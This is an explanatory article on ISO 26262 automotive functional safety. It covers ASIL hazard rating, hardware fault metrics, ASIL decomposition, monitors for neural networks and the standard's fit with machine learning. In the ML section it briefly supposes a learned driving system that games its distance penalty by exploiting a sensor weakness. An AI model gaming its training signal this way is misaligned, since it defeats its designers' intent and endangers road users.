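# ISO 26262 and its safety integrity levels as a model for AI safety

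## What the standard is and how it rates a hazard

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a steering motor that turns by itself or a brake controller that drops a command. Carmakers and their suppliers follow the standard voluntarily. It uses a four-step scale, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Engineers rate the danger a malfunction would pose, and the rating determines how strictly they must develop the system and how much evidence they must produce. People concerned with AI safety have taken an interest in the standard because it ties the care required to the danger.

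ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for safety-related electronics in places such as nuclear plants and oil platforms. IEC 61508 uses Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, each with a target failure rate. A SIL 3 component in continuous operation, for example, must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in ten million per hour, according to *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an Electronic Design article by two engineers at the software firm QNX. An ASIL instead grades the danger of a situation and doesn't set a single failure rate for the whole function, although ISO 26262 does set numerical targets for hardware.

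The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011. It had ten parts and covered passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes, according to *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a review for the US road safety regulator. The second edition, published in December 2018, has twelve parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) lists additions including requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles and guidance for semiconductors. Part 1 is the vocabulary and Part 2 covers management. Parts 3 to 7 follow a product from concept through system, hardware and software development to production, service and scrapping. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, Part 8 covers supporting processes, Part 9 covers ASIL analysis, Part 10 provides guidelines,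 Part 11 covers semiconductors and Part 12 covers motorcycles.

The 2018 edition remains in force, but a third edition is in preparation. When work on it was just starting, Ward (2024), head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date in a talk, *Developments in ISO 26262*. In June 2026 the entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still showed a working draft, and the comment period on the second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* had closed only that March. A working draft normally goes through several rounds of balloting before publication, so the 2027 date looks hard to meet. Part 3, which contains the rating method, is due to be renamed "Product development at the item level", according to the project entry for *Road vehicles* from DIN, the German standards body.

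### From a system to a hazardous event

The rating takes place in a step called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), before the design is settled in detail.

Engineers first define the item, meaning the vehicle-level system under analysis. One example is electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the torque the driver applies at the steering wheel, and a column still connects that wheel mechanically to the road wheels. Steering and braking used to be separate units, but Ward points out that carmakers now run many functions on a few central computers, which makes it harder to say where one item ends.

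The next step is to list the possible malfunctions. Becker, Brewer and colleagues did this for the US Department of Transportation in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*. They took each function of the steering system and asked how it could malfunction. For example, if the sensor that detects the driver's steering torque measures it in the opposite direction, the car may move sideways when nobody has steered it that way, a hazard they call unintended lateral motion. They also used a second method, which starts from the commands a controller can issue and looks for circumstances in which each would be unsafe. Together the two methods identified four vehicle-level hazards for electric power steering and six for steer-by-wire, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

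This step limits the later ones because only listed hazards get rated. Van Eikema Hommes notes that brainstorming and checklists, which the standard accepts, rely on participants' past experience and so may miss hazards in technology with little history. ISO 26262 does not cover hazards that arise when everything works as built, which a related standard addresses.

Engineers then pair each hazard with driving situations. Unintended lateral motion at walking pace in a car park is one hazardous event, the same motion on a motorway is another, and each gets its own ratings. When rating an event, engineers assume the malfunction has happened and ignore any safety mechanism inside the item, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes. Counting a planned safeguard would lower the rating that determines how good the safeguard has to be.

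### The three ratings and the table

Each hazardous event receives a rating for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The classes below follow *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017), which uses the 2011 edition of the standard.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
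| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
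| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often the car is in a given situation, not how likely the fault is. Motorway driving is rated E4 no matter how reliable the steering motor is. Engineers can also rate exposure by duration, in which case E3 covers situations that take up 1% to 10% of average operating time.

A zero in any of the three columns means that the event needs no ASIL. For everything else the standard has a lookup table:

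| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management: a company's ordinary quality processes suffice. Half of the 36 combinations end there, and exactly one gives D.

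Adding the three class numbers reproduces every cell of the table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) presents the assignment this way. The sum is only a mnemonic, because the class numbers are labels for ordered categories, and the severity classes in particular have no common unit with the other two.

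Adding the severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) ratings works fairly well because neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability differ by roughly a factor of ten in probability. Moving up one class is therefore like adding one to a logarithm, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the underlying probabilities. No one multiplies the ratings themselves, though the formula "risk equals probability times harm" might suggest doing so. For example, S3, E4, C1 and S2, E2, C3 both have a product of 12, but the first event is ASIL B and the second is ASIL A.

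The last step is to write a safety goal, a top-level requirement that addresses the hazardous event. The goal takes the event's ASIL, or the highest ASIL if it covers several events. Engineers phrase the goal as a function to preserve and leave the technical solution open.

### Steering at speed

Suppose a car is on a motorway when its power steering motor applies a strong torque that nobody commanded. The car may hit a barrier or another vehicle, and people may die, so severity is S3. Driving at speed is part of almost every trip for an average driver, so exposure is E4. If the pull is sudden and hard, fewer than 90% of drivers will hold the lane, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which makes the event ASIL D. The safety goal might be that the steering system shall not move the vehicle sideways without a command.

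If the crash is just as deadly (S3) and the road just as common (E4), but the motor is so weak that 99% of drivers can hold the wheel against it, controllability is C1. The event then drops two levels to ASIL B, solely because of what drivers are expected to do in the second or two after the fault.

The same gap appears in industrial records. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that produces unwanted drive force at a city intersection while slowing from 40 km/h, with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. Engineers rated the hazard S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B, because the distance and the braking already under way left the driver a realistic chance to avoid the collision. A language model given the same case rated it C3, which resulted in ASIL D.

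Van Eikema Hommes gives an example with an even lower rating. A driver leaves a motorway by a tight curved ramp with adaptive cruise control engaged, the radar loses the car in front, and a rear-end collision follows. Severity is S3. The standard's exposure tables put exit ramps at E2, and its examples put the loss of a driver assistance function at C0 or C1. The result is QM, so this potentially fatal event needs no ASIL, although another situation may still raise the hazard's final rating. Van Eikema Hommes objects that nobody had shown evidence for the C0 or C1. The review recommends using severity alone, as the aviation software guideline DO-178C already does, whenever valid statistics for the other ratings are missing. Some in the industry reply that this would make cars more expensive. The cost argument has force, but Khastgir and colleagues observe that the cost of strict development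 also makes companies lean towards low ratings.

### What controllability assumes about people

Controllability assumes an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training. Electronic Design questions how exact the 90% and 99% thresholds are, asking which drivers the 90% refers to and how often "usually" is. Testing could settle some of this, but even if every participant in a trial avoids harm, it takes 29 participants to support the 90% threshold with 95% confidence and 299 to support the 99% threshold. Van Eikema Hommes also notes that drivers' reactions depend on the details of warnings and controls, which do not yet exist when engineers assign the ASIL.

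Partial automation makes the assumption less reliable. At Level 2, as defined by the engineering body SAE International, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must take over at once when necessary. People are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene. Becker and colleagues therefore split Level 2 into two cases, one with an engaged driver and one with a driver who cannot take over immediately and safely. An analyst can rate each hazard under both and treat the inattentive driver as foreseeable misuse. The inattentive driver is a practical concern. Between May 2016 and March 2019, the US crash investigator, the NTSB, examined four crashes of cars in partial automation, three of them fatal.

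The time a handover takes affects the rating. Suppose cars on a motorway prompt their drivers to resume control, and half the drivers do so within 4 seconds, but the slowest fifth need 10 seconds or more. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 120 metres in 4 seconds and about 306 metres in 10. If an obstacle is 200 metres ahead, the typical driver takes over in time but the slowest fifth do not, so the event is rated C3.

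These hypothetical drivers get a clear prompt, which a steering fault may not provide. The spread of response times matters more for controllability than the median, because C1 and C2 depend on the slowest 1% and 10% of people, so a system that suits the typical driver can still be rated C3.

If a car has no driver, the cautious approach is to assume C3 for every event. Controllability then no longer distinguishes one event from another, and the rating depends only on severity and exposure. The table still gives B for a light injury in an everyday situation (S1, E4) and A for a deadly event in a very rare one (S3, E1), so Electronic Design overstates the effect when it concludes that every safety-related component of a driverless car would be ASIL D. Some events may also rate below C3, because the definition of controllability includes passengers and bystanders, who can sometimes get out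 of the way.

The problem also arises in practice. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) reports a HARA for a vehicle that shields roadworks on the motorway hard shoulder without human supervision. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues) proposes a version of HARA tailored to automated driving. By contrast, iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* describes a document that covers only manual driving and excludes automated steering and hands-free misuse.

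*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed replacement for controllability, dividing it into transferability and predictability. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving function to a backup and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. Its classes run from T0, a seamless transition, to T3, no usable fallback, and engineers assign the class from the lower confidence bound on the measured success rate. They must also compare the fallback specified in the design with the one achieved in a given scene, since a plan to pull onto the shoulder won't work if the shoulder is blocked. Predictability is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a response.

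Engineers can measure this by injecting faults, but the thresholds for each class have not yet been calibrated. Using transferability in the ASIL table raises a deeper problem. Unlike a driver, who is outside the faulty item, a backup system may well be part of it, and HARA deliberately gives no credit for safeguards inside the item. If a good fallback lowers the ASIL, engineers may build that same fallback to a less demanding level. Shinde and colleagues propose both measures as supplementary evidence, not as a replacement for the existing process. This avoids the circularity only as long as nobody uses them to lower the rating.

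### Do different raters reach the same level?

Different teams should rate the same hazard the same way, because the rating decides how much work a company must do. Khastgir and colleagues tested this in a workshop with twelve practitioners from Europe and North America, eight of them functional safety specialists who had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions. In three groups of four, they assessed a fully automated pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. In each of four 25-minute rounds, every group rated the same two events, the pod running into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking without cause. Group membership changed after the first and third rounds.

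In the first round, no two groups agreed on either event. Their ratings ranged from A to C for the collision and from QM to B for the braking. In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, which requires strict safety development, and the third rated it QM, which requires only ordinary quality control.

Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability, based on quantities such as speed, distance and time to collision. The three groups still gave each event three different ASILs in that round. In the fourth round, all three rated the unintended braking ASIL A, but their collision ratings still differed by up to two levels. The agreement on ASIL A was partly luck. One group had chosen S2 and the others S1, so by the sum rule they must also have disagreed about exposure or controllability, and the differences cancelled out. The researchers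 had provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings varied widely.

Khastgir and colleagues interpret the later rounds as a sign that rules can reduce variation. This interpretation is generous, because the study had three groups and no comparison group without rules, and everyone had already discussed both events twice. The disagreement is harder to dismiss, given who the participants were, but they were rating a sparsely described driverless pod, which is a severe test of a method built around drivers.

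The industry responded with J2980, a recommended practice first issued in May 2015. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) sets out a method with worked results, but only for collisions caused by motion control systems such as steering and braking. The committee started with these systems because their hazards tend to have the highest ASILs. SAE International's 2023 revision kept the same scope. Khastgir and colleagues criticised the original for offering only one table, which linked severity to the speed and type of collision, and no guidance on exposure or controllability. For exposure, engineers can use a catalogue of driving situations from the German car industry association, VDA. Kemmann's *SAHARA* (2015) replaces brainstorming with a structured model, so that results depend less on who takes part. Controllability has received the least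 guidance of the three ratings.

People agree more under better conditions. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 industrial HARA cases, all about unintended drive force, and had two functional safety engineers review each case independently after a calibration phase. The engineers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. This figure somewhat overstates the method's reliability, because the engineers were checking existing records, the 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings, and the single malfunction was a familiar one. But the engineers also had shared training and a precise description of the scene, including speeds and distances. The workshop groups lacked both, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

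Wu and colleagues then gave the cases to nine language models. The models described hazards plausibly but rated them poorly. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights every ASIL class equally, compared with 0.171 for a handful of fixed rules about speed, weather and distance. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the share of ASIL A to C events they wrongly placed in QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Misjudged controllability was a main source of error, and on that rating alone the fixed rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

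## Splitting a requirement and proving it is met

Once a safety goal has an ASIL, engineers must design a system that meets it and show that it does. The evidence they need depends on the kind of fault. A random hardware fault, such as a transistor burning out in the steering motor's drive circuit, can happen at any time without anyone having made a mistake. Engineers describe it by a failure rate, which they usually estimate from records of similar parts. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design or production, such as a wrong sign in the steering software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults and prescribes working methods for systematic ones, which become stricter as the ASIL rises.

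### Numbers for hardware

Engineers state failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. They use these rates to calculate three figures for the hardware behind a safety goal.

The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that cannot violate the goal through one fault alone. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on building safety-critical systems around a safety case, gives the formula:

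single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λSPF + λRF) / Σλ

Here λ is the failure rate of a safety-related part. λSPF is the rate of faults that violate the goal directly and have no safety mechanism to catch them. λRF is the rate of residual faults, which get past an existing safety mechanism.

The latent fault metric covers faults that do no harm by themselves but disable a backup. It is the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults the safety mechanisms or the driver can detect. Finally, engineers estimate the hourly rate at which random faults will violate the safety goal.

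| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Violations of the goal per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) |

The ASIL B figures are recommendations, and ASIL A has no targets. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO* (2016) lists the same hourly rates and puts a car's typical working life at 9,500 hours. At exactly 10 FIT, about 95 cars in a million would have a hardware fault that violates the goal during that working life.

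The same article uses a power steering system as an example. The circuit that drives the motor can fail and steer the car without a command, at a rate of 28 FIT, nearly three times the whole ASIL D budget. The designers add a check that compares the commanded current with the measured one and opens a relay if the two disagree. According to the article, this check catches 90% of the failures, which leaves 2.8 FIT. The other 25.2 FIT cause harm only if the check has also failed, for instance because the relay is stuck closed. A stuck relay could go unnoticed for years, so the car tests the relay at every start.

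Taken alone, this circuit has a single-point fault metric of only 90%. Engineers calculate the metric over all the safety-related hardware, so better-protected parts can raise the overall figure to 99%. The results are only as accurate as the failure rates used, and published rates for the same kind of component vary widely. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* also warns that automated driving needs far more powerful computers, which make many of these analyses very burdensome or even impossible.

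### Why software gets no failure rate

Software doesn't wear out. A bug that makes a program fail will do so every time the program has the same inputs and internal state. A failure rate could still be defined as how often driving produces the inputs that trigger the bug, but that rate is hard to measure. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a program fails less than once in 100 million hours, a company would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take one car driving day and night about 34,000 years.

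ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2011) therefore grades methods in tables, which mark each one as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither (o) for each ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example of error handling in software. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, in which the system drops to a reduced function when something goes wrong. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended. A company may use methods not in the tables if it justifies them.

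These methods mostly check software against its requirements, which is a serious limitation. Van Eikema Hommes points out that most software-related accidents come from requirements that were wrong or missing. Code that correctly implements an incomplete requirement can pass every check in the tables.

### Splitting a requirement

Developing a whole system to ASIL D is expensive, so the standard allows ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to independent elements, each of which may then carry a lower ASIL.

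| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D(D) + QM(D), C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) |
| C | C(C) + QM(C), or B(C) + A(C) |
| B | B(B) + QM(B), or A(B) + A(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the original level, so B(D) means ASIL B methods applied to part of an ASIL D requirement. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues describe the splits in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* as simple arithmetic, in which QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the parts must add up to at least the original. The sum is a convention, and nobody has measured whether two ASIL B developments are together as safe as one ASIL D development.

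Splitting a D requirement into two B requirements, written B(D) + B(D), is attractive because it can cost less. Azevedo and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that the largest jump in cost comes between B and C, and they use a rough scale of 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D. On that scale, two B elements cost 40, which is less than the 50 for a single D element.

Engineers can split a requirement into parts with lower integrity levels only if each part would achieve the original goal by itself. Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, prefer the name "requirements decomposition", because engineers split the requirement, not the equipment. FS Micro, a functional safety consultancy, discusses one of their examples, in which steering is divided between a car's front and rear wheels and the rear wheels are given ASIL A(D). If the front wheels jam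 at full left lock, the rear wheels can't keep the car on course, so the requirements aren't redundant. One control unit also commands both axles, so the elements aren't independent either. According to FS Micro, companies often mistakenly start by asking how to build an ASIL D function out of ASIL B parts.

The choice narrows further when the same parts contribute to more than one hazard. Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018), in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, modelled an electric braking system in which losing both batteries disables all four brakes. They rated loss of the rear brakes ASIL C, for which B(C) for one battery and A(C) for the other would be enough. But loss of all four brakes is ASIL D, so the two batteries' levels must add up to 4 instead of 3. Across six hazards, their model contained 11,573 minimal combinations of failures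 that could cause harm, too many to balance by hand.

### What counts as independent

Two elements are independent if no single cause can disable both and a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Engineers check this with a dependent failure analysis, in which they look for a shared power supply, clock, sensor or memory, and also for a shared compiler or a shared misunderstanding of the specification. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that both requirements keep the original ASIL if engineers can't show sufficient independence.

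A small shared cause can undo the benefit of redundancy. Suppose each of two channels fails at 1,000 FIT, the safety goal is violated only when both have failed, and nobody notices the first failure. Over a 9,500-hour life, the combined rate is the product of the two rates times the lifetime, or about 9.5 FIT, just inside the ASIL D target of less than 10 FIT. If only 1% of each channel's failures come from a common cause, such as a voltage spike, that adds 10 FIT and the design misses the target. Analysts are prone to overlooking shared causes because they tend to believe that events they have drawn separately in a fault tree are independent.

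Freedom from interference is a weaker condition, and it applies even when nobody has split a requirement. It means that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement there. It matters most when software of different levels shares a computer. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes cars that run ASIL D braking, ASIL B perception and QM entertainment on the same hardware. The entertainment software must not overwrite the braking software's memory or take its processor time. If engineers can't show that it won't, they must develop all the software that shares the computer to the highest ASIL present.

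Decomposition lowers only the requirements for systematic faults. A processor with a QM(D) requirement needs no special software process, but FS Micro notes that its hardware must still meet the ASIL D targets for random faults. Engineers must also integrate and test the elements at the original ASIL, and how independent the reviewers must be depends on the ASIL of the safety goal.

### A learned component and a simple monitor

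Decomposition seems to offer a way to use a neural network in a safety-critical function. The network performs the difficult task, and a simple conventional monitor intervenes when the network is wrong. If the monitor meets D(D), the network can be QM(D), but if the monitor meets only B(D), the network must also meet B(D). The standard recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and easier to verify.

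*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. It illustrates a successful split with a simpler system, an ordinary lane-keeping assistant. A violent steering torque would overwhelm a driver even with both hands on the wheel, so that hazard needs an ASIL D mechanism, and a limiter that caps the torque is enough. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, but an attentive driver can correct that, so the remaining hazard usually rates QM. The company can then set a target that it can demonstrate in road tests, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours.

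The limiter doesn't need information about the lane's position. Emergency braking for pedestrians is harder to monitor because the danger is a failure to brake. The monitor has to detect the pedestrian independently to determine that the car should have braked.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a monitor for this kind of perception, called FAME. Engineers write safety rules in a formal logic, and software turns them into a small program that monitors the network's inputs and outputs. They present this as ASIL decomposition, pairing a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor at, for example, ASIL B, plus a verified way of bringing the car to a safe state, but they give the network no level. This doesn't satisfy the standard's rule, because with the monitor at B(D), the network needs B(D) too, which the monitor was meant to avoid. The alternative is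 to develop the monitor and the safe-state mechanism to D(D), and to show that they can meet the safety goal without the network.

The experiment suggests that they couldn't. Yang and Wang ran a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times without an internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 99%. The test also favoured the monitor, because Yang and Wang counted failures using the same property that the monitor checks.

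In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". On the road, however, the monitor can't check a label against what the object really is, because the car relies on the detector to identify pedestrians.

A monitor can detect a perception error when the error contradicts other information. In one scene, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor caught the failure because it had been tracking that person a moment earlier. A radar echo from a spot that the camera network reports as empty can also expose an error. But a rule about objects already classified as pedestrians cannot catch someone the network has never detected, unless another source of information reveals that person.

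### Are two networks independent?

A second network could provide redundancy, but a copy of the first does not protect against systematic faults because, as Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes, redundant elements of the same design behave in the same faulty way. Training the second network on similar data helps less than it seems to. If neither training set contains people lying on the road, both networks may miss such a person, however different their internal structures are. Using separate sensors and separately collected data makes shared failures less likely, though dense fog can still degrade a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, at the same time.

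Werling and colleagues show how much depends on whether sensors fail independently. In their example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the combined system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, 100 times as much data as the calculation needs.

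Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 blinds two sensors at once. The combined system then fails about 90 times as often as the calculation predicts. A sample of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case more than a third of the time, so the test data could look as if the sensors failed independently. Werling and colleagues present independence as an assumption for a first analysis, but it is a poor starting point for two networks trained on similar data. Engineers would have to run both networks on the same difficult scenes and count how often they fail together.

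### Leaving the AI unrated

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers should often make a separate conventional function responsible for safety instead of trying to prove the AI safe. Testing cannot provide enough assurance for a safety-critical network. Restricting which AI techniques are allowed, constraining how the network learns, or blocking any output that a monitor doesn't approve all give up some of the ability that made AI attractive. People usually want AI for its performance, and can leave safety to other systems. A nuclear plant, for example, has a separate system that shuts the reactor down, and railway signals go to "stop" when they detect a fault. If a separate function prevents harm, a bad decision by the AI causes an unnecessary shutdown, which is a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. The AI can also go on learning in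 service, since the safety argument doesn't depend on what it has learned.

Where no separate safety function exists, they propose a monitor that watches the state of the system and hands control back to the old, conventional controller. Engineers must then support three claims:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds and transfers control before the state becomes unsafe.
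- The conventional controller can keep the system safe from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the conventional controller fail.

In ISO 26262 terms, the monitor and the old controller must together meet the full ASIL D(D) requirement, and the last claim is called freedom from interference. For many machines this is a better plan than certifying a network, because engineers already know how to support each claim.

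The approach requires somewhere safe to go and, as Winther and Fredriksen accept, a system that changes slowly enough for the monitor to switch in time. They also accept that AI may be the only realistic option in autonomous driving. For cars, they suggest replacing camera-based lane assistance with a cable buried in the road, which would mean digging up every road the car uses. They also propose avoiding collisions with radar, lidar and simple rules. This is more practical, but a car that brakes for every solid echo will also brake for harmless objects, and hard braking on a motorway is itself dangerous.

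Werling and colleagues, writing from industry, also find that the division between a simple limiter and an unrated lane-keeping function fails at Level 3 and above, because no driver is ready to correct errors the limiter lets through. The perception and control components must therefore meet strict requirements themselves. BMW's system operates only up to 60 km/h.

### The safety case and who checks it

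Finally, the company must assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its stated use. Van Eikema Hommes describes the ISO 26262 version as a compilation of the work products from each step, which the company uses to show that it followed the process. Birch and colleagues (2013) distinguish this argument about the process from one about the product itself in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*.

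For the power steering system, a process argument might be that the team carried out the fault tree analysis and a qualified reviewer approved it. A product argument would be that a failed drive circuit cannot steer the car, because the current check opens the relay in time, and that engineers confirmed this by injecting the fault. The process argument is useful because nobody can test for every systematic fault. But it leaves out why this design is safe, and a company can follow every step while working from an incomplete hazard list. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, focuses on the product argument.

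ISO 26262 requires three kinds of check on this work. Confirmation reviews examine important documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety case. A functional safety audit examines whether the company followed the required process. A functional safety assessment judges whether the item achieves functional safety, so it is the natural place to test the product argument.

The standard also specifies how far the checker must stand from the people who did the work:

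| Degree | Who performs the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is recommended; if the company does it, another person must perform it |
| I1 | The check is required, by another person |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone outside the department, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

Audits and assessments need I3 at ASIL D, I2 at C and I0 at B, and the standard does not call for them at A. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every level, which is sensible because a mistaken low rating would also reduce all the later checks.

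Van Eikema Hommes doubts that independence works as intended. Outside reviewers may not know the technology well enough to find its weaknesses, and the development team will show them the evidence that supports its own conclusion. Many companies also have too few specialists to spare one who has no connection to the project. Van Eikema Hommes suggests that having the engineering team apply good practice throughout may be more effective. Good practice would catch more faults than a late inspection, but it doesn't replace the inspection. The team has deadlines and shares whatever assumptions went into the design, and only an outsider with authority over release can stop the product from shipping.

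## Applying the standard to a machine learning component

ISO 26262 assumes that people write software from a specification. A machine learning (ML) component doesn't fit this assumption, because engineers train it on examples and nobody writes the rules it follows. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo listed the problems this causes in applying the 2011 edition. Later documents have taken up most of these problems, but the list is still useful for understanding what those documents are for.

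### Five problems

**Hazards without a malfunction.** ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The Waterloo researchers wanted a broader definition, because a driver who trusts a good steering assistant too much may stop watching the road even though nothing has malfunctioned. The existing definition does cover some failures that sound unusual. For example, a car trained with a penalty for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. The cause is a badly designed penalty, which is an ordinary design fault.

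A machine learning component can have faults with no counterpart in hand-written code, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable network structure, so engineers need special tools to find them. The result is still a wrong output for some input, which existing methods of failure analysis can handle.

Under ISO 26262, engineers check each design step against a specification, so that a reviewer can trace the finished code back to the hazard it addresses. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers use a training set instead. This is a poor substitute because a training set contains a limited number of cases, and often few of them are dangerous situations.

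In end-to-end learning, a single network can turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, without separate steps for finding the lane and planning a path. ISO 26262 relies on dividing software into small parts with stable functions. Even if researchers find such parts inside a trained network, retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* therefore advised that the standard should not encourage end-to-end learning.

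The researchers counted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of which apply to individual software units. About 40% of those 34 make no sense for an ML component because they were written for code. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no meaning in a neural network. Others carry over, such as fault injection, which testers can do by cutting a network's connections or changing its weights. But the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong mostly to the lower ASILs, which leaves the largest gap at the higher levels, where the risk is greatest.

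### Working with half a specification

The 40% figure weights every technique equally. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, refined it by giving highly recommended techniques twice the weight of recommended ones. They identified two obstacles to applying the standard to machine learning, the lack of a specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained model, and calculated how much of the standard's checking still applies under each.

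| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians usually faces both obstacles, so its developers can use at most the lower figure in each column, which is about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods.

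Salay and Czarnecki proposed a decision gate before any ML development begins, under which engineers must use conventional programming for any safety requirement they can specify completely. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs ML, but "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" does not, because radar, lidar and conventional signal processing can do it. The second requirement also covers pedestrians, so it is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

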